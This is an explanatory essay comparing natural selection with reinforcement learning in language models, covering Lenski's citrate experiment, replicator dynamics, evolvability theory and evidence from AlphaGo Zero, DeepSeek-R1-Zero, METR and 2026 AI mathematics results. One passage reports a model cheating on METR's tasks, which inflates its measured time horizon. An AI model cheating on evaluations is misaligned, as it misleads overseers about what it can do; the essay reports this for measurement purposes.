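The long delay may have occurred because citrate use needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or because it needed an ordinary mutation that worked only after certain earlier ones. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by reviving frozen samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from samples taken during the first 15,000 generations. Samples from after about generation 20,000 were significantly more likely to produce them. The population's history had evidently made citrate use easier to evolve, an effect called potentiation.

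Blount and colleagues found the decisive mutation in 2012. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. The mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a copy of this gene next to a switch that is active in oxygen, so the bacteria could now make the protein and take in citrate with oxygen present. They grew very weakly on citrate at first, but later mutations improved their growth until the citrate users became common.

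*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015) describes one of the earlier mutations that made citrate use more likely to evolve, in a gene called gltA. The mutation helped cells grow on acetate, another food source, so selection could favour it before any cell used citrate. Later it helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction. Timing also seems to have mattered. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, argue that the lineage had to remain capable of benefiting from citrate until it faced less competition from cells with other helpful mutations. Even after 30 years, only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to use citrate.

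Critics think that Lenski's experiment made citrate use look harder to evolve than it is. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) defends earlier work in which the same group obtained 46 independent citrate-using strains within 12 to 100 generations. In that work, the bacteria stayed in a liquid containing citrate long after their other food ran out, so even very weak growth on citrate was a large advantage. In Lenski's experiment, the bacteria receive fresh glucose every day, and a weak citrate user gains little before the next transfer. The two results are compatible because ordinary *E. coli* could acquire the necessary mutations, but under Lenski's conditions the first of them brought too little benefit to spread until the population had changed in other ways.

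### Targets that selection cannot reach in time

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) models how the time needed to find a new function grows with the length of the gene. It represents a gene as a sequence of $L$ letters from the four-letter alphabet of DNA. A sequence performs the function if it matches an ideal sequence at enough positions, and all other sequences are equally fit. The population therefore drifts at random, with no direction from selection, until it reaches a sequence that performs the function.

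Two random sequences match at about a quarter of their positions. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the function needs more than a quarter of positions to match, the expected search time grows exponentially with $L$, because random mutations spoil good sequences more often than they improve them. When half of the letters are right, a mutation is equally likely to hit a right letter or a wrong one. It always spoils a right letter, but corrects a wrong one only a third of the time. The population therefore tends to drift back towards matching at a quarter of positions, even if it starts just a few mutations from the target.

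The average bacterial gene is about 1,000 letters long. A random sequence of that length has about a one in $10^{64}$ chance of matching the ideal one at half or more of its positions. Bacteria have existed for at least 3.5 billion years, and that much time allows at most about $10^{14}$ generations. If $10^{30}$ bacteria, roughly the number alive today, had each tried a new random sequence in every generation, they would have tried $10^{44}$ sequences, far too few to make such a match likely. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that when a single search takes exponential time, running many independent searches doesn't solve the problem unless their number is also exponential. Exchanging genes, as sexual organisms do, speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length $L$, which isn't enough either.

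Their solution is to start from a sequence that is already close and to keep making new copies of it. Cells often duplicate genes by accident, and the spare copy can change while the original does its old job. Suppose that a duplicate of 1,000 letters is two mutations away from a new function. Each mutation can change any of the 1,000 letters to any of three others, so the chance that the next two mutations are the right ones is

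$$\frac{2}{3000}\times\frac{1}{3000}\approx\frac{1}{4.5\text{ million}}$$

Most duplicates drift away and never succeed. But if duplication keeps supplying new ones, a few million attempts will probably be enough, even with no selection along the way. Doubling the length of the gene makes this search four times as long, but it would roughly square the $10^{64}$ attempts needed from a random start. Chatterjee and colleagues call this repeated supply of duplicates a regeneration process, and it gives a mathematical reason why new genes often resemble old ones.

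Chatterjee and colleagues' negative results depend on the assumption that fitness is flat outside the target. They also consider landscapes in which fitness rises towards many scattered targets, and find that the search can still take exponential time if the slopes don't extend far enough. But a real gene can be useful for something else while it is changing, as in exaptation. Some functions may also be common enough for a random search to find. For example, David Bartel and Jack Szostak isolated a new RNA enzyme from a large pool of random sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues accept that this can happen for short sequences but doubt that it can for long ones.

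The experiments and calculations point to the same limit. Selection can assemble a trait from dozens of interdependent parts, as it did with EQU, provided that most of the parts were useful when they appeared. It can also cross a gap of one or two mutations that give no benefit on their own, particularly in a large population. But it can't be expected to produce a trait that needs many specific mutations, has nothing similar to build on and gives no benefit until the last mutation is in place.

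### How predictable the results are

The outcome of evolution can be much easier to predict than the route. Under the full set of rewards in Avida, nearly half of the populations evolved EQU, so anyone who knew the rewards could have named it as a likely outcome. But the first organisms to perform EQU were between 51 and 721 mutational steps from the same ancestor, and the function depended on as few as 17 instructions in one organism and as many as 43 in another.

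Viruses can show the same pattern. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found that a virus population's history affected which mutations it acquired, but not the traits it ended up with. Separate lineages in nature have also evolved similar solutions. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* describes the rotating motors that drive the whip-like tails of bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms that evolved them independently. Such cases show that some solutions are easy to reach from several starting points. But they are a biased sample, because a list of traits that evolved twice leaves out those that evolved once or never.

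Epistasis is a large part of why evolution is hard to predict. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if every mutation had the same effect regardless of the others, earlier mutations would not affect which later ones were beneficial. When a mutation helps only in the presence of certain others, a population's past determines which mutations can help it next. The outcome can still be predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starving populations repeatedly evolved in parallel, although many of the mutations were beneficial only after certain earlier ones. If the first mutation in a chain is very likely and makes the second very likely, a biologist who knows the chain can predict both.

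The evolution of citrate use was hard to predict because nobody knew the chain of changes it required. Biologists knew that the liquid was full of citrate and that using it would be a great advantage. But at generation 20,000 the potentiated bacteria could not yet feed on citrate, so a test of that ability would not have distinguished them from the other eleven populations. The difference emerged only when Blount and colleagues let the frozen cells evolve again. Once the ability had spread, it also changed the conditions for later evolution. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes how the population split into bacteria that used both citrate and glucose and a minority that specialised in glucose.

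## How far reinforcement learning resembles natural selection

Like natural selection, reinforcement learning makes whatever already succeeds more common, so it might also struggle to produce abilities that help only after several changes. For a simple enough model, the two processes follow the same equation. The rest of the resemblance depends on experiments or analogy and supports weaker conclusions.

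### The replicator equation

Suppose a model has a fixed list of possible responses to one prompt, each with its own adjustable score, as in the earlier REINFORCE example. Response $i$ has score $s_i$, probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, and the average reward is $J$. The ordinary policy gradient changes $s_i$ at the rate $p_i(r_i-J)$, so a common response's score changes faster than that of a rare response with the same reward.

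A variant called the natural policy gradient measures a step by how far it moves the probabilities instead of the scores. In this model, that cancels the leading $p_i$, and each score changes at the rate $r_i-J$. Under softmax, a response gains probability when its score rises faster than the average score:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\Big(\frac{ds_i}{dt}-\sum_j p_j\frac{ds_j}{dt}\Big)=p_i\,(r_i-J)$$

The sum disappears because the differences between the rewards and their average themselves average to zero. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the remaining equation is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. In biology, $p_i$ is the share of a population that belongs to type $i$, $r_i$ is that type's fitness, and $J$ is the average fitness.

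Over a step of size $\eta$, the equation multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta r_i}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, which is the idealised sharpening formula. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same update for a model that is penalised for moving away from its current distribution.

Take three responses, of which A and B are correct and C is wrong. With $\eta=\ln 2$, a reward of 1 doubles a response's weight. A population of 40 organisms of type A, 10 of type B and 50 of type C would change in the same way if each A and B left two offspring and each C left one. The next generation would have 80, 20 and 50, out of 150. The last column shows an ordinary gradient step that reaches the same accuracy:

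| Response | Reward | Before | After a natural-gradient step | After an ordinary-gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40% | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| B | 1 | 10% | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| C | 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Responses A and B are equally good. The natural gradient keeps A four times as common as B, while the ordinary gradient widens the gap. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient always widens the gap between the best responses if one starts out more common.

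This explains why two analyses of GRPO appear to conflict. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) assumes a natural-gradient flow and finds that GRPO preserves the ratios between correct solutions. Rad and colleagues use the ordinary gradient for plain GRPO and find that the most common correct solution takes over. Neither assumption quite fits a real language model, in which every response depends on the same parameters. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) partly adapts the equation to real networks by applying the natural gradient to the softmax step and the ordinary gradient to the network that produces the scores.

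### What selection alone can't do

Suppose a fourth response, D, is correct but has a probability of zero. Doubling zero gives zero, so selection will never produce D. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can reweight lines of reasoning the base model already has but can't reliably go beyond them. This is the sharpening claim in mathematical form.

Taken literally, this rules out nothing, because softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. If training could average over every possible response, rarity would hardly matter. A response with a probability of one in a million would reach about one half after its odds doubled 20 times, and one with a probability of one in $10^{20}$ would need only 67 doublings. But training uses only the responses it samples. Selection in a finite population has the same limit, since a population of a million organisms won't contain a type that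 occurs once in $10^{20}$.

The analogy is therefore more useful if we treat the sampled rollouts as the population and the model as the process that produces each new generation. A response missing from the rollouts then has a frequency of zero, and something other than selection has to introduce it.

Sampling also causes random changes, which biologists call genetic drift. In the standard Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of the one before. Rad and colleagues show that sampling a finite group of rollouts adds the same kind of noise to GRPO. Suppose a model can solve a problem by either of two equally good methods, and each new model copies the mixture found among eight sampled solutions. The chance that two random solutions use different methods would halve in about five rounds. If each update moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the sampled mixture, the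 noise would match that of a population of 800, and halving would take about 550 updates.

*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) derives a similar result for a learner that chooses between two actions with noisy rewards. Besides selection and drift, its approximation contains a term labelled mutation, because it pushes the learner back towards choosing both actions equally often. The term has the same form as two-way mutation between two genotypes. But it can only make the less frequent of the two existing actions more common, so it doesn't explain how a third could arise.

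### Sources of novelty

Sampling is one source of new responses. If each token in a 1,000-token response has an 80% probability given the tokens before it, the whole response has a probability of about one in $10^{97}$, so almost every long rollout is one the model has never written before. Most of the differences are in wording and don't affect the reward, much as many mutations don't affect fitness. Occasionally, however, a rollout combines familiar steps in a new and useful order.

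Neural networks also generalise from what they learn. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares networks that learn from samples of earlier networks' output with the Wright–Fisher model. Pure copying would lose any item missing from a sample. The networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen. As a result, they lost variety more slowly than drift alone predicts, but they also preserved spurious items. This comparison involved copying without rewards, but it shows that a network can pass on more than the examples it received.

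In reinforcement learning, the same property lets one success affect responses that training never sampled. Suppose training rewards response $y$ to prompt $x$ with advantage $A$. For a small step $\eta$, the effect on another response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

If every prompt had its own separate scores, the product of the two gradients would be zero and nothing learned on one prompt would carry over to another. With shared parameters, the product can be positive or negative. A positive product allows practice on short tasks to prepare a model for long ones, as in the implicit curriculum.

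Barzdukas and colleagues built a case in which the effect is harmful. They fine-tuned a small model to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% but reduced accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

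In another version, the two characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. Training on the questions that the Chinese-reasoning character answered made the model reason in Chinese more often on both kinds of question, although the language never affected the reward. Similarly, selection for one trait in animals can spread another that depends on the same genes. The researchers deliberately tied the behaviours together, so their experiment shows that this can happen in a language model, but not how often.

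### Parallels of different strength

| In evolution | In reinforcement learning | Support for the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency and fitness | Probability and reward | Exact for fixed responses under the natural gradient |
| Genetic drift | Luck in which rollouts training samples | Mathematical approximation for simple policies |
| Loss of variety | Fewer distinct correct solutions | Theorems for simple policies, experiments on language models |
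| Useful intermediates | Partial credit and easier tasks | Theorems and experiments in both fields |
| Mutation | Sampling and shared parameters | Similar role, different mechanism |
| Old parts in new roles | Skills from one task used in another | A few experiments |
| Crossing a fitness valley | Finding a method whose first steps lower the reward | Suggestive only |

How much variety survives depends on the algorithm as well as on the reward. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analysed STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. For two correct solutions $a$ and $b$, they found

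$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}=\frac{p_a-p_b}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the total probability of all correct solutions. The more common solution keeps gaining on the other. By contrast, their analysis of DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, found that it makes correct solutions equally likely. A bonus for entropy also pulls the ratio back towards one, so it can preserve variety much as mutation does in a population.

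*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method designed around this tension between selection and variation. Without an answer key, the method rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. It also gave extra credit for unusual reasoning, added an entropy bonus and let rare successes gain probability faster. After training on AIME 2024 problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 42.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 16 attempts, up from 30.0% before training. An earlier method that rewarded only agreement with the majority lowered the score to 18.5%. Without the credit for unusual reasoning, the new method still reached 37.4%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on that credit.

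The evidence for reuse comes from experiments in which training on one task prepared a model for another, as practice on colour patterns did in the robot-sorting game. Earlier mutations similarly made it easier for *E. coli* to evolve citrate use. But nobody has shown that the resemblance extends beyond the outcome to the internal changes.

The parallel is weakest for fitness valleys. An organism with the first of two necessary mutations can leave descendants for many generations, and each descendant is another chance to acquire the second. An outcome reward never reinforces the steps of a failed rollout, so a failed rollout has no equivalent of descendants. But a single rollout can contain many unusual steps, so a model may cross a gap in one attempt that a population would need several generations to cross. The formulas for how long a population takes to cross a valley therefore don't apply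 to training.

### Evolution as a restricted form of learning

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, offers a different way to compare the two processes, by asking which functions evolution could learn with realistic resources. In his model, an ideal function $f$ gives the best reaction, +1 or −1, to every combination of conditions $x$. An organism's actual reactions are $r(x)$, and its performance is

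$$\text{Perf}_f(r)=\sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is how often each combination occurs. The score runs from −1 for an organism that is always wrong to +1 for one that is always right. In each generation, evolution tries a limited number of mutants on a limited number of experiences. It moves to one that does measurably better if there is one, and otherwise to one that does about as well. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets close to a perfect score from any starting point, with the population size and number of generations growing only polynomially.

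Suppose an organism should react only when switches 1 and 4 are both on, and every switch is on half the time. An organism that always reacts scores −0.5. One that reacts whenever switch 1 is on scores 0.5, and one that reacts only when both are on scores 1. Each change raises the score, and Valiant proves that functions of this kind are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common.

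Parity functions are not evolvable, for the same reason that they were hard to learn from outcome rewards. An organism that counts all but one of the switches in the hidden subset scores 0, the same as an organism that counts only wrong switches. A learner that could study individual examples would learn parity easily, because each example gives an equation about the hidden subset. With 20 switches, slightly more than 20 examples would usually be enough. Evolution is weaker than learning in general because it uses only the total score.

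*The Learning Power of Evolution*, by Feldman and Valiant, describes Feldman's result that evolution can learn a class of functions if and only if a learner could acquire it from estimates of how strongly the target correlates with functions the learner chooses. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends this equivalence to targets that change over time, as in a changing environment.

Reinforcement learning has more information than Valiant's organisms, because the policy gradient uses which response to which prompt earned each reward. A proof that evolution can't learn something therefore doesn't automatically apply to reinforcement learning. But Michael Kearns proved that no efficient method that relies on estimated averages over examples can learn parity, and policy-gradient training is ordinarily such a method.

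Valiant suggests that evolution builds complex mechanisms in stages, with each stage using the functions from the previous one as inputs. The resulting complexity has no limit "as long as each layer is on its own beneficial". Rewarding the digital organisms for simpler functions met this condition, and a good curriculum meets it for a language model.

### Where the two processes differ

Mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, while a gradient gives a direction in which to change every parameter. The gradient is a large advantage once the model has succeeded, because training can adjust the whole network at once to make that success more likely. With an outcome reward, though, the model has to reach its first success by trial and error, as evolution does.

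Pre-training makes these trials much better than random mutations. The enormous search times that Chatterjee and colleagues calculated for a random gene therefore have little bearing on a model that already has relevant skills. They may still apply to an ability for which pre-training supplied nothing useful.

Reinforcement learning is closer to selective breeding than to evolution in the wild, because developers choose the tasks and rewards. A developer can reward a program that compiles but fails its tests, just as a breeder can favour a trait that would be useless in nature. Developers can also return to an earlier copy of the model when a run goes wrong.

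Training involves far fewer attempts than natural selection. At 768 rollouts per step, as in the robot-sorting game experiment, a thousand steps would produce 768,000 attempts. A population of a million organisms produces about 140 billion over the 140,000 generations it takes to cross the neutral gap in the earlier example. However, the model's attempts are far better informed, so rollouts can't be converted into an equivalent number of organisms.

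### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is the best-known criticism of evolutionary analogies for AI. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI capabilities that some people expect because human abilities grew so quickly once our brains had evolved. Pope argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks.

Evolution works on two levels, since genes build brains and brains then learn. At a conservative estimate of two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Nearly everything a brain learned was lost when the animal died, until human culture began to preserve some of it. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers put most of their computing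 power into training one large model and don't discard billions of learning steps for each one they keep, so a new process couldn't produce a similar speedup by preserving discarded learning.

He concludes that if we understand why something happened in evolution, and the cause is missing from AI, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress. This is a strong objection to using human history to predict a leap in AI. It is a weaker objection to the comparison here, which is between two ways of selecting variants and rests on an equation that both follow. But the same test applies to each further parallel. For example, the long wait for citrate use is no evidence that language models will have long plateaus unless the causes are similar.

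A later commenter asked whether reinforcement learning on very long chains of thought had brought back the two-level structure, because a model can now do a lot of work within a rollout before it gets any reward. Another replied that training can update the model on the contents of its reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps what it has learned from one rollout to the next. The reply seems right about GRPO, which makes every step of a successful rollout more likely, including a method the model discovered halfway through. In this respect, reinforcement learning accumulates discoveries more directly than natural selection does.

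### Predictions the comparison supports

The comparison is most useful for predicting where training will stall. If an ability needs many steps that the model rarely takes, and no step is rewarded until all are in place, increasing the reward for the finished ability shouldn't help. There are theorems to this effect for simple models, and both the digital organisms and several language models failed under these conditions. The comparison also gives good reason to expect that training will reduce variety unless something maintains it, and that unrewarded behaviour will sometimes spread along with rewarded behaviour.

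We can't use the analogy with natural selection to predict when an ability will appear or how suddenly, because that would require counterparts to mutation rates and population sizes, which nobody has worked out for language models. The analogy also doesn't set a limit on what training can produce, because a broad enough set of tasks may reward intermediate steps that nobody expected to lead to new abilities.

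More tentatively, two models with the same score on a task may differ greatly in how easily they would learn it with further training. Researchers could test this with the method Blount and colleagues used on their frozen bacteria, by training each saved copy of a model several times and counting how often the ability appears.

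## Evidence from the most capable AI systems

We can't tell from the parallel with natural selection how far reinforcement learning will get in practice, so we need evidence from real systems. In 2017 DeepMind's game-playing programs reached superhuman strength without pre-training. The language models of 2026 have solved famous problems in mathematics, but reinforcement learning is only one of several reasons they are capable.

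### Learning board games from random play

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, learned the board game Go from nothing but the rules. Its neural network started with random parameters. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf p$, and a prediction $v$ of who will win. Before each move, the program simulated 1,600 continuations, using the network to decide which moves to explore and how good the resulting positions were. Moves that attracted more simulations got a higher probability in a second distribution, $\boldsymbol\pi$, which usually favoured much stronger moves than the network did alone. The program picked moves for both sides from $\boldsymbol\pi$ and recorded the winner as $z$, which is +1 or −1. Training then reduced

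$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner, the second when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third when the parameters grow too big. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 5%, but simulations that start with it keep ending well. The search might start 40% of its simulations with that move. Training would then push the network's probability towards 40%, so the next search would start from a better network.

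After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had found corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that professionals did not know. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it at Go within the first day of training.

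A network with random parameters can't play Go in any practical sense. If a strong game took 100 moves and each had one good option among 200, random play would produce it about once in $10^{230}$ attempts. So reinforcement learning can create a capability that the starting network lacked, unless lacking a capability means having exactly zero probability of producing it.

Self-play made this possible by always supplying an opponent of matching strength. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every game and learn nothing from the results, while an evenly matched player sees both wins and losses. The opponent also improves whenever the player does, so the program had a curriculum without anyone writing one. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how the quality of the games rose with each round.

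The search also mattered, because it gave the network better moves than its own to imitate. DeepMind trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. It scored 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without. Taken literally, that gap means the version with the search would be favored by over 100,000 to one. GRPO has no comparable source of better answers, since it learns only from responses the model itself produced.

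*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program trained by nearly the same method to play chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. Although the method was general, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

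These results refute any claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen. They don't settle whether the same is true for language models, because board games are unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. A computer can simulate every move exactly, and the list of legal moves is short. Proving a theorem involves no opponent, and random attempts at a proof, unlike random games, practically never earn a reward. Developers avoid this problem by pre-training the model, which also makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

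### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model

R1-Zero is the most informative public case at large scale, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and that majority voting raised the score to 86.7%. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. This is close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

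The rise in pass@1 is consistent with both sides of the dispute. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model might solve about 93% of the problems or only about a sixth of them, depending on how evenly its successes were spread across the problems. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have published the base model's score with hundreds of attempts per problem. Both models can be downloaded, so an outside group with enough hardware could measure it.

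Such a comparison would also have to account for response length. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. If the trained model writes ten times as much per answer as the base model, ten attempts by the base model use about as many tokens as one by the trained model.

DeepSeek gives the base model much of the credit, writing that pre-trained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". The pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks training on this text enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

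The best-known sign of a new capability was an "aha moment", when a partly trained R1-Zero stopped in the middle of an algebra problem to re-examine its work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the base model already did this. Reinforcement learning therefore made the behavior more common, although the base model may have been much worse at correcting the errors it checked for. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) concludes instead that this kind of training is "not merely reranking", but Yue and colleagues used that project's models in many of the comparisons where base models caught up with the trained ones.

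### What more computing power buys

DeepSeek spent about 100,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which was only 3.75% of the computing used for pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite this figure and note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning on its o3 model as on the earlier o1. Their own experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of computing $C$ follows an S-shaped curve:

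$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model that starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60% and $B=2$ reaches 45% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 54% at $2C_{\text{mid}}$ and about 58% at $4C_{\text{mid}}$. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half.

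Every run had a ceiling, which is consistent with the sharpening claim, but a plateau in one run may instead reflect a flaw in the training method. The ceiling moved when the researchers changed training details unrelated to the base model's abilities. Calculating the network's last layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, and longer responses also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the computing for reinforcement learning.

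The study can't show whether any run went beyond its base model, because Khatri and colleagues measured the average pass rate and not coverage. Training could have raised the ceiling by finding new solutions or by making better use of old ones. They also trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, so the curves are weak evidence of what happens when a developer keeps adding harder tasks.

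### Time horizons with eight attempts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. If reinforcement learning had only made models more reliable, horizons should have grown much faster when measured with one attempt per task than with eight, because extra attempts already make up for unreliability.

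Soon after Yue and colleagues published their results, a reader with access to METR's data made a quick check:

| | GPT-4 | o1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 7.8 times |
| Eight attempts | 24 minutes | 151 minutes | 6.3 times |

That is about 3.0 doublings with one attempt and 2.7 with eight. The reader estimated that pass@8 would have improved barely half as much as pass@1 if all of the progress had come from reinforcement learning and it had only sharpened the base model. So greater reliability probably doesn't explain all of the progress, but o1 may also have had a better base model than GPT-4, which would raise the scores in both rows. The difference between the rows could be noise, and eight attempts are too few to measure abilities that show up once in a thousand.

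No newer version of this check seems to be public, although the data for one exist. METR (2026) reports typically eight attempts by each model at each of around 230 tasks, and its results for GPT-5 suggest what a new check might show. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would solve over 99% of these tasks at least once in eight attempts, but it solved only about two-thirds. Eight straight failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so GPT-5 may be able to solve some of the tasks it always failed.

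A new check would also have to account for cheating. eWeek (2026) reported that in METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers all measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Pass@k makes cheating a bigger problem, because a model that cheats successfully in 10% of attempts will do so at least once in 57% of sets of eight attempts.

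### Mathematics in 2026

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions can be reversed. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, dates the problem to 1939 and reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. The disproof was a counterexample (*A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Smithsonian Magazine). A counterexample can be hard to find but short to write down, so someone with enough attempts and a good checker could in principle find one by sampling.

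Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an unreleased research model's attempt that August to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The model did not find a proof, but it drew on decades of earlier work to raise the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to MindStudio, a software vendor, 60 copies of Claude tried about 650 approaches that failed, while a staff member who was not a mathematician kept telling the model to continue.

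On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude and written in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines and several independent programs had checked the result. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately checked the 1,484,729 definitions and statements the theorems depend on, presumably including many from Lean's existing library.

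Nobody could get such a proof by sampling it whole from a base model, because even a tiny error rate compounds over about 1.5 million pieces. But Lean checks each piece separately, so after a mistake the model has to retry only that piece. A model that got each piece right only 1% of the time would need about 150 million tries, if it were given the right list of statements to prove. Length is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a version with only 76,000 lines appeared within five days.

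The length of the proof is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The harder part was finding a chain of statements that led to the hypothesis, and Lean can't check whether a correct statement brings the proof closer to it. Alpöge helped with this part by choosing the approach and guiding the early work, although he says Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

It is still fairly safe to conclude that the system as a whole did more than retrieve what people had written, because no proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for pre-training to supply. It is also fairly safe to conclude that AI wasn't just solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, who points out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign.

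The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also weakens the objection that sharpening must soon reach a low limit. If reinforcement learning only made the base model's existing steps more reliable, then those steps were enough for the proof when combined with search, tools and some expert guidance. The proof doesn't show whether this is what happened or whether training supplied something more.

The possible causes of the results in the August and November attempts are hard to separate. A non-mathematician encouraged the model in the first attempt, while the second involved an expert in the field. The model, the approach and the time available may also have differed. Anthropic has not published the base models, so outsiders can't repeat either attempt on a model that hasn't had reinforcement learning.

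### How a laboratory could separate the causes

A laboratory has the saved copies of its models that outsiders lack. It could choose problems solved after the end of the pre-training data, fix a budget for computing, and change one thing at a time:

| Keep the same | Compare | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, number of agents, guidance | The model before and after reinforcement learning | The effect of reinforcement learning |
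| Tools, number of agents, guidance | Reinforcement learning and an equal amount of further text prediction | Whether the type of training matters |
| Model, guidance | One agent without tools and the full system | The effect of tools and search |
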